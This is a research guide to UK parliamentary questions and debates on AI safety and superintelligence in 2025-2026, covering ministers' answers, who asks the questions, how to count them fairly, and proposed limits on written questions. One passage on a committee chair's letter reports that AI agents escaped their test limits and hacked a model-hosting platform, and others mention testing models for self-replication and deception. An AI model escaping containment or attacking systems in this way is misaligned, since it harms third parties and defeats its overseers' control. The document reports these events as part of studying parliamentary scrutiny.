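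The £115 million covers two new programmes in the Defence Investment Plan, one on AI biosecurity and one to build a government capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the money is split between them, so it would be inaccurate to cite the full sum as spending on loss of control.

Three days before the statement, the chair of the Commons science committee had written to Narayan about one of the incidents. In the letter, which the House of Commons published, the chair asked what reporting requirements applied and whether they were adequate. The statement names no requirement to report incidents of this kind. Narayan did not tell MPs until October that the government was considering how to identify and report near misses, as part of possible changes to the cyber security bill.

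HCWS314 is probably the most important written entry on loss of control, but it contains neither that phrase nor "superintelligence". "AI agents" and "agentic" therefore belong on the list of search terms.

Lord Goldsmith's question HL3440, tabled four days after the statement, received a much less candid reply. He asked what discussions the government was holding with other governments about the need for an international regulatory approach to superintelligent AI. Lord Wood of Anfield answered for the Foreign Office on 28 September. He described AISI's exchanges with its counterparts abroad and a UK-chaired international network that works on measuring and evaluating AI, and repeated that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. He did not use the word "superintelligent" or mention any discussion of regulation with other governments.

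Both forms of cooperation could provide evidence for a treaty, but neither is a negotiation about one. Lord Wood's silence about treaty talks is equally consistent with the government holding none and with it not wanting to disclose them. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government had by then told the press it did not support a private member's bill to ban superintelligence, which Lord Wood did not mention either.

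### Ministers' oral replies

In the Lords, peers can respond to a minister's evasive reply within a minute or so. They repeatedly asked ministers about superintelligence there in early 2026.

On 22 January a peer asked for a timetable for legislation on AGI and superintelligence. According to the copy of Hansard on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Leong, a government whip answering for the technology department, described the work of existing regulators and gave no timetable. Four days later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked what plans the government had to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Lloyd replied that there was a debate about its definition and "whether it is achievable". This is more sceptical than the written text, which always pairs the uncertainty with an assurance that the government takes the possibility seriously. Another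 peer pointed out that the promised consultation on AI legislation had not appeared. Baroness Lloyd said she would keep the House informed "should and when" the government brought one forward, so she did not commit to holding it.

The most revealing exchange is the debate of 29 January (full text in Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium on developing superintelligent AI. He argued that countries had agreed arms treaties in equally hostile times, and that no state would gain from losing control of its own military systems. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, said that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, and that a one-sided halt would favour states like North Korea. Baroness Neville-Jones considered a moratorium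 highly desirable but impossible in the short term because of American opposition.

Lord Clement-Jones argued that regulating AI at the point of use assumes people can still control the system they are using. They would already have lost control of an AI more capable than its regulators, he said, so the rules would have to apply to development. His objection also applies to most of the written answers. Ministers apply point-of-use regulation only to "most" AI systems, but AISI has no power to order a developer to stop.

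Baroness Lloyd's reply contains neither "moratorium" nor "superintelligence". Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), which has her speech on its own, shows that she ended with the government's ambition to lead in developing and deploying AI: "This is the way that will keep us safest of all." Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, took this as a dismissal of the proposal. That is a fair reading of the strategy, though Baroness Lloyd did not explicitly reject a moratorium, nor did she confirm, as another peer had asked, that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. Her argument that leading in AI makes the country safe appears in none of the written answers on superintelligence, but it explains better than any of them why the government was not seeking a halt.

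On 3 February a peer asked when the government expected superintelligence. Lord Leong told the House that "some experts believe that AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He was reporting other people's forecasts, so it would be wrong to cite 2030 as the government's own estimate. He also said that AISI tests models against "clear red lines", including self-replication and deception. Neither point appears in the written answers on superintelligence and loss of control. He did not say what happens when a model crosses a red line, which would be a good subject for a written question.

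Oral replies are less reliable on details, however. Lord Leong said that AISI had carried out more than 30 such tests "in the last couple of months", whereas Baroness Lloyd had said five days earlier that it had tested more than 30 models, without limiting this to recent months. His reply on 3 February also refers to a "principal SPACE framework". The next day, a peer tabled Lords question HL14281, asking where the government had published this framework. Baroness Lloyd's three-paragraph answer of 13 March does not mention it. The most likely explanation is that Lord Leong said "principles-based framework" and the transcript was wrong, since he had spoken on 22 January of regulators applying shared principles. Checking the recording before quoting an odd phrase can help catch such errors.

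Some answers to oral questions are in neither Hansard nor the database. In a debate on 8 January, partly reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), Lord Leong promised to write to peers whose questions he had no time to answer, and to place a copy in the Library. Readers who find such a promise in Hansard can look for the letter among the Library's deposited papers.

The government's strongest warning also came in an oral session, when Andy Burnham told the Liaison Committee on 30 November 2026 that AI development might soon involve few humans or none. The Prime Minister's Office quotes him as calling this "a dangerous tipping point". Ten months earlier, a minister had told the Lords that people were still debating whether superintelligence was achievable. Burnham called the danger "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds better AI without human control, and the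 term is worth including in later searches.

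## Establishing which MPs and peers press these questions

Finding out who asked a question takes more work than finding the answer. The API identifies each asker by a number, and some copies of the questions leave the name out. Counting each member's questions is a useful start if the person counting also reads them, because a simple count favours members who ask about everything.

### Counting by person, party and House

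The procedure has five steps:

1. Run all the search terms for both Houses, merge the results, remove duplicates by `id` and drop any question whose `isWithdrawn` field is true.
2. Match each `askingMemberId` to a name, party and House.
3. Read the questions and remove those on other subjects.
4. Group questions that one member tabled together on one subject.
5. Count the people, the questions and the groups, by party and by House.

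The second step shows who asked Commons question 22249, which drew the January 2025 commitment to binding requirements. The API record gives the asker as member 350 and leaves the name empty, though a query with `expandMember=true` should fill it in. The number also appears in the address of the member's page on Parliament's site, which in this case is UK Parliament's *Sir John Hayes*, the Conservative MP for South Holland and The Deepings. Members can change party, so it helps to check which one the member belonged to on the day of the question. According to the Hansard Society, two of the 20 MPs who asked the most questions in late 2025 were independents formerly in Reform UK.

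Parallel Parliament's pages for single questions often omit the asker, but the minister's reply or the MP's own page may identify them. When an MP asked about the national security agenda for AI in October 2025, Narayan referred "the hon. Member for Huntingdon", the Conservative Ben Obese-Jecty, to an earlier answer. The text of question 66798, on statutory powers for AISI, matches an entry of the same date on Parallel Parliament's page for Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP for Dewsbury and Batley.

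The copies of HL10993, HL11455 and 94824 do not name the asker either. Anyone counting these questions should list their askers as unidentified until they have looked up each question by number and date on UK Parliament's search page, which shows the asker's name and party.

Lord Taylor's record shows why the third step matters. He asked 24 questions from 1 to 13 July 2026, according to *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026* (2026), which he publishes on his own site. Of these, 22 concerned AI, on subjects that included air traffic control, homework and astronomy. Only one mentioned frontier AI, and it was about cyber risks to the financial sector. A count of questions containing "artificial intelligence" would make him look like a leading voice on AI safety, even though most of his questions were about other AI topics.

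Lord Taylor does sometimes ask about safety. In June 2026 he asked about human control of AI systems, the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos model, and businesses that run autonomous agents without human oversight. His list shows 15 questions for the week of 29 June, three more than the Lords allows, so its dates need checking. Neither HL10993 nor HL11455 appears in the list under the date it was tabled, so it would probably have been a mistake to attribute them to him because he asks so many questions.

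An MP's total can vary greatly depending on whether grouped questions are counted separately. In spring 2026, 23 of the latest 50 questions on Parallel Parliament's page for Mohamed concerned AISI, frontier AI or loss of control. He tabled them on only four dates, and ministers gave ten different answers. On 10 July 2025, for example, he tabled question 66798 and a more precise one asking whether AISI would get powers to carry out audits, approve the training of powerful models and shut down unsafe systems. Both received the same answer. It is best to report both the number of questions and the number of dates, since 23 questions alone would suggest a longer campaign.

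Dates and question numbers can also mislead. Mohamed's page gives 2 January 2026 for five of the 23 questions, but that was during the Christmas recess, so he may have submitted them on different days. Neighbouring numbers do not prove that the same MP asked both questions. Commons question 114724, on the National Risk Register, comes immediately before one of Mohamed's but is not among the 50 on his page.

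The records also include a `memberHasInterest` field, which is true if the member declared a relevant interest. It is false for Hayes's question. The field does not identify the interest, so the next place to look is the member's entry in the register of interests. Spoken declarations give more detail. When Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, opened a debate on an AI bill on 4 June 2026, he told peers that he advises the Crown Estate, Endava and the law firm Simmons & Simmons (Parallel Parliament). An interest is worth reporting, but it does not show that anyone else wrote the question.

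### Askers whom the records identify

The members below are a documented sample, not a full count.

| Asker | Party and House | Question and date of tabling | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sir John Hayes | Conservative, Commons | 22249, 7 January 2025 | Legislation on AI safety |
| Iqbal Mohamed | Independent, Commons | 23 questions, July 2025 to February 2026, including 66798 | AISI's powers, frontier models, loss of control |
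| Baroness Eaton | Conservative, Lords | HL11310, 24 October 2025 | Superintelligence and national security |
| Lord Robathan | Conservative, Lords | HL12651, 3 December 2025 | Risks of superintelligence |
| Alison Griffiths | Conservative, Commons | 3880, 21 May 2026 | Security testing of AI that public bodies buy |
| Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park | Conservative, Lords | HL3440, 11 September 2026 | International regulation of superintelligence |
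| Victoria Collins | Liberal Democrat, Commons | 45125, 19 November 2026 | AI security during the UK's G20 presidency |

Five of these seven people are Conservatives, but Mohamed, an independent, asked 23 of the 29 questions. Either the Conservatives or Mohamed could therefore appear to lead on the subject, depending on whether one counts people or questions. Neither count supports a claim about Parliament as a whole, because the table contains only questions whose askers were easy to identify.

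Mohamed's questions are the most specific in the sample. In January 2026 he asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model if AISI judged it a serious weapons risk. He also asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their models as Google DeepMind had. Narayan answered the first question by citing powers in existing sectoral laws, such as the power to keep risky suppliers out of public contracts, and declined to comment on the second.

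A question does not establish the asker's position. Lord Robathan's question about the risks of superintelligence could have come from someone who wants a ban or from someone who thinks the fears are exaggerated. To learn what he wants, a researcher would need his speeches or votes.

### Who does not appear in a count

Some of the members most active on superintelligence have pursued it without written questions. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, raised it twice in the Lords in January 2026, in an oral question and in the debate on a moratorium.

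Counting speakers in Hansard can also mislead, because a member may speak in an exchange on superintelligence without pressing for action on it. In the Lords exchange of 3 February, one peer said that most experts expect artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and praised the government's proportionate approach. Westminster Brief's copy of the exchange also does not attach names to the speeches.

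Committee chairs can also write to ministers directly, and these letters don't count towards their total of written questions. Dame Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote one on 4 September 2026 after OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. She asked whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. She also asked how confident it was in developers' safety evaluations, and requested a reply by 18 September, which she said she intended to publish. A letter like this probably puts more pressure on a minister than a single written question would.

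Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, went furthest by introducing the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reported that the bill was drafted by ControlAI, a non-profit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. The bill would ban the development of superintelligent systems and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison. It would also restrict their precursors and require the government to seek a global ban.

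ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual in one way. A system counts only if it can seriously damage the country's security because of its ability to disable, evade or override the human authorities responsible. The ban would not cover an AI that surpassed people at every intellectual task but could not do this. Sobel argued in the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and that it would amount to a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". Private members' bills rarely become law, and this one does not have the government's support, but it still reveals far more about Sobel's position than a written question could.

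Lord Nagaraju, a Labour peer, asked on 5 October 2026 whether the Lords would pilot a recurring question slot on AI. According to UK Parliament, the Senior Deputy Speaker replied that the responsible committee had no such plans and pointed to existing procedures such as topical oral questions. A search for members who press the subject therefore has to cover those procedures as well as written questions.

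### Evidence that campaigns prompt questions

Campaign groups may also be behind the written questions, given ControlAI's part in the Sobel bill. In general, organisations do suggest questions to MPs. In April 2026 the Procedure Committee asked two MPs whether members should submit questions for charities, lobby groups or party headquarters. In the transcript published by UK Parliament, Wendy Chamberlain acknowledged that charities and other organisations see an opportunity in this. Alex Burghart, a Conservative frontbencher, said that people outside Parliament suggest questions to him but that "any question I ask is my question".

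The best evidence on superintelligence concerns Lord Hunt, who opened his January debate by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me" (Parallel Parliament). He did not say what the support was, and he was speaking in a debate, not asking a written question. The entries for Baroness Eaton, Lord Robathan and Lord Goldsmith include no similar thanks.

Timing alone cannot fill that gap. Baroness Eaton asked about superintelligence and national security on 24 October 2025. Two days earlier, according to *Taylor Tabled 2025-2026*, Lord Taylor had asked about warnings from the head of MI5 on autonomous AI. Baroness Eaton may have been responding to the same warnings, to a campaign or to neither. A statement from the member, or a campaign briefing that predates the question and contains the same distinctive wording, would be much better evidence.

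### What totals can and cannot show

A rise in questions on AI safety may only reflect a rise in written questions overall. The Hansard Society found that MPs tabled an average of 604 written questions per sitting day from July to December 2025, compared with 296 between 2010 and 2024. The average reached 777 in October 2025. In the second half of 2024 it was 317, so questions on AI safety would have had to nearly double in a year to keep their share of the total.

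A few MPs ask a large share of the questions. Of the 524 who asked any in the second half of 2025, the top ten tabled 22% of the questions and the top twenty tabled 35%. But the top ten's share had barely changed since the first half of the year, while the median MP's rate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 questions per sitting day, so the increase in questions did not come only from the most active MPs.

By June 2026, Obese-Jecty had tabled 4,549 questions, 2,264 of them to the Ministry of Defence, according to Beyond the Vote's *Written questions by Obese-Jecty*. His 241 questions to the science department would place him high in any ranking of those who question it, but they are only 5% of his total, and that department dealt with much besides AI. Mohamed asked far fewer questions, yet nearly half of his latest 50 were about AI safety. The share of a member's questions on a subject is a better guide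 to their priorities than the number, though the number better indicates how often ministers have had to respond.

Party totals need the same care. Labour MPs who asked at least one question in late 2025 averaged 34, while members of other parties averaged 124. None of the 20 most frequent askers was Labour. This is to be expected when Labour is in government, since opposition MPs rely more on written questions to scrutinise ministers. If a Labour MP asks one question about AISI out of 34 and a Conservative asks two out of 124, the Conservative has asked twice as many, but AISI accounts for about 3% of the Labour MP's questions and less than 2% of the Conservative's. Lord Hunt and Sobel, who put a moratorium and a ban before Parliament, are both Labour.

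A question is also weak evidence of a member's own expertise. The Hansard Society suggests that larger staffs, easier online submission and AI tools may all have contributed to the increase in written questions, though it cannot say by how much. Sites such as TheyWorkForYou may also have contributed by publishing totals, which puts pressure on MPs to look active. The Procedure Committee heard that people use the number of questions to measure how hard an MP works. Publishing a ranking of members by the number of AI safety questions they ask may therefore encourage more questions without improving their quality.

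Counts from before and after May 2026 may not be fully comparable either. According to UK Parliament, the Commons Table Office began using its AI tool for finding near-duplicate questions that month, so clerks would now be more likely to notice a pair like Mohamed's two questions on AISI's role in national security.

### The plan to limit questions

The Procedure Committee's report of 15 September 2026 found that a small number of MPs were submitting so many questions that they disadvantaged colleagues who asked few, and that this "could be construed as an abuse of the system". Some MPs were using questions for routine research that their staff or the Commons Library could do. The committee also worried that MPs take less personal responsibility when staff or outside organisations are involved. It accepted AI as a drafting aid, provided MPs remain fully responsible for their questions and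 ministers for their answers.

Answering written questions from 2025 cost £17.7 million, an average of £219 per answer. At that rate, the 14 questions Mohamed tabled on 20 February 2026 would have cost about £3,000. The actual cost was probably lower because officials reused standard text for most of the answers.

The committee also criticised the government. It recommended a public dashboard, updated monthly, of how well each department answers, and said that departments must never withhold from an MP what they would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act. That could matter for AISI, since a researcher can use a successful freedom of information request to show that an earlier written answer left something out.

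The most contested proposal is the limit on questions during recesses. MPs submitted almost 6,500 over the summer of 2026, compared with no more than 2,000 a year before 2025, and seven MPs submitted more than half of the 2026 total. The proposed formula would have allowed each MP 70 that summer. The government accepted the plan and agreed to keep the daily limit for sitting days, as Self reported, but called it "a ceiling not a target". Alan Campbell, the Leader of the Commons, is to put a motion to the House.

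Obese-Jecty objected that the government was "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny" while leaving questions unanswered for months. He said only three of the last 87 oral questions he tabled were selected. His complaint about delays has some basis, as he told the Commons on 13 April that he had waited more than four months for answers to three questions on special educational needs (Parallel Parliament, *Point of Order Debate*, 2026).

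Slow answers are a good reason to hold departments to account, but they do not show that 70 questions in a summer are too few. Even a much stricter rule would probably affect few MPs, since the Hansard Society found that only eight averaged more than ten questions per sitting day in late 2025. The Society also warned that new restrictions could fall mainly on the opposition, which is a stronger form of Obese-Jecty's objection. The change would probably have little effect on AI safety questions, since Mohamed's largest batch was 14, well within both the daily limit and the proposed summer one. If the Commons approves it, though, a fall in AI safety questions after a long recess may reflect the new limit rather than a loss of interest.
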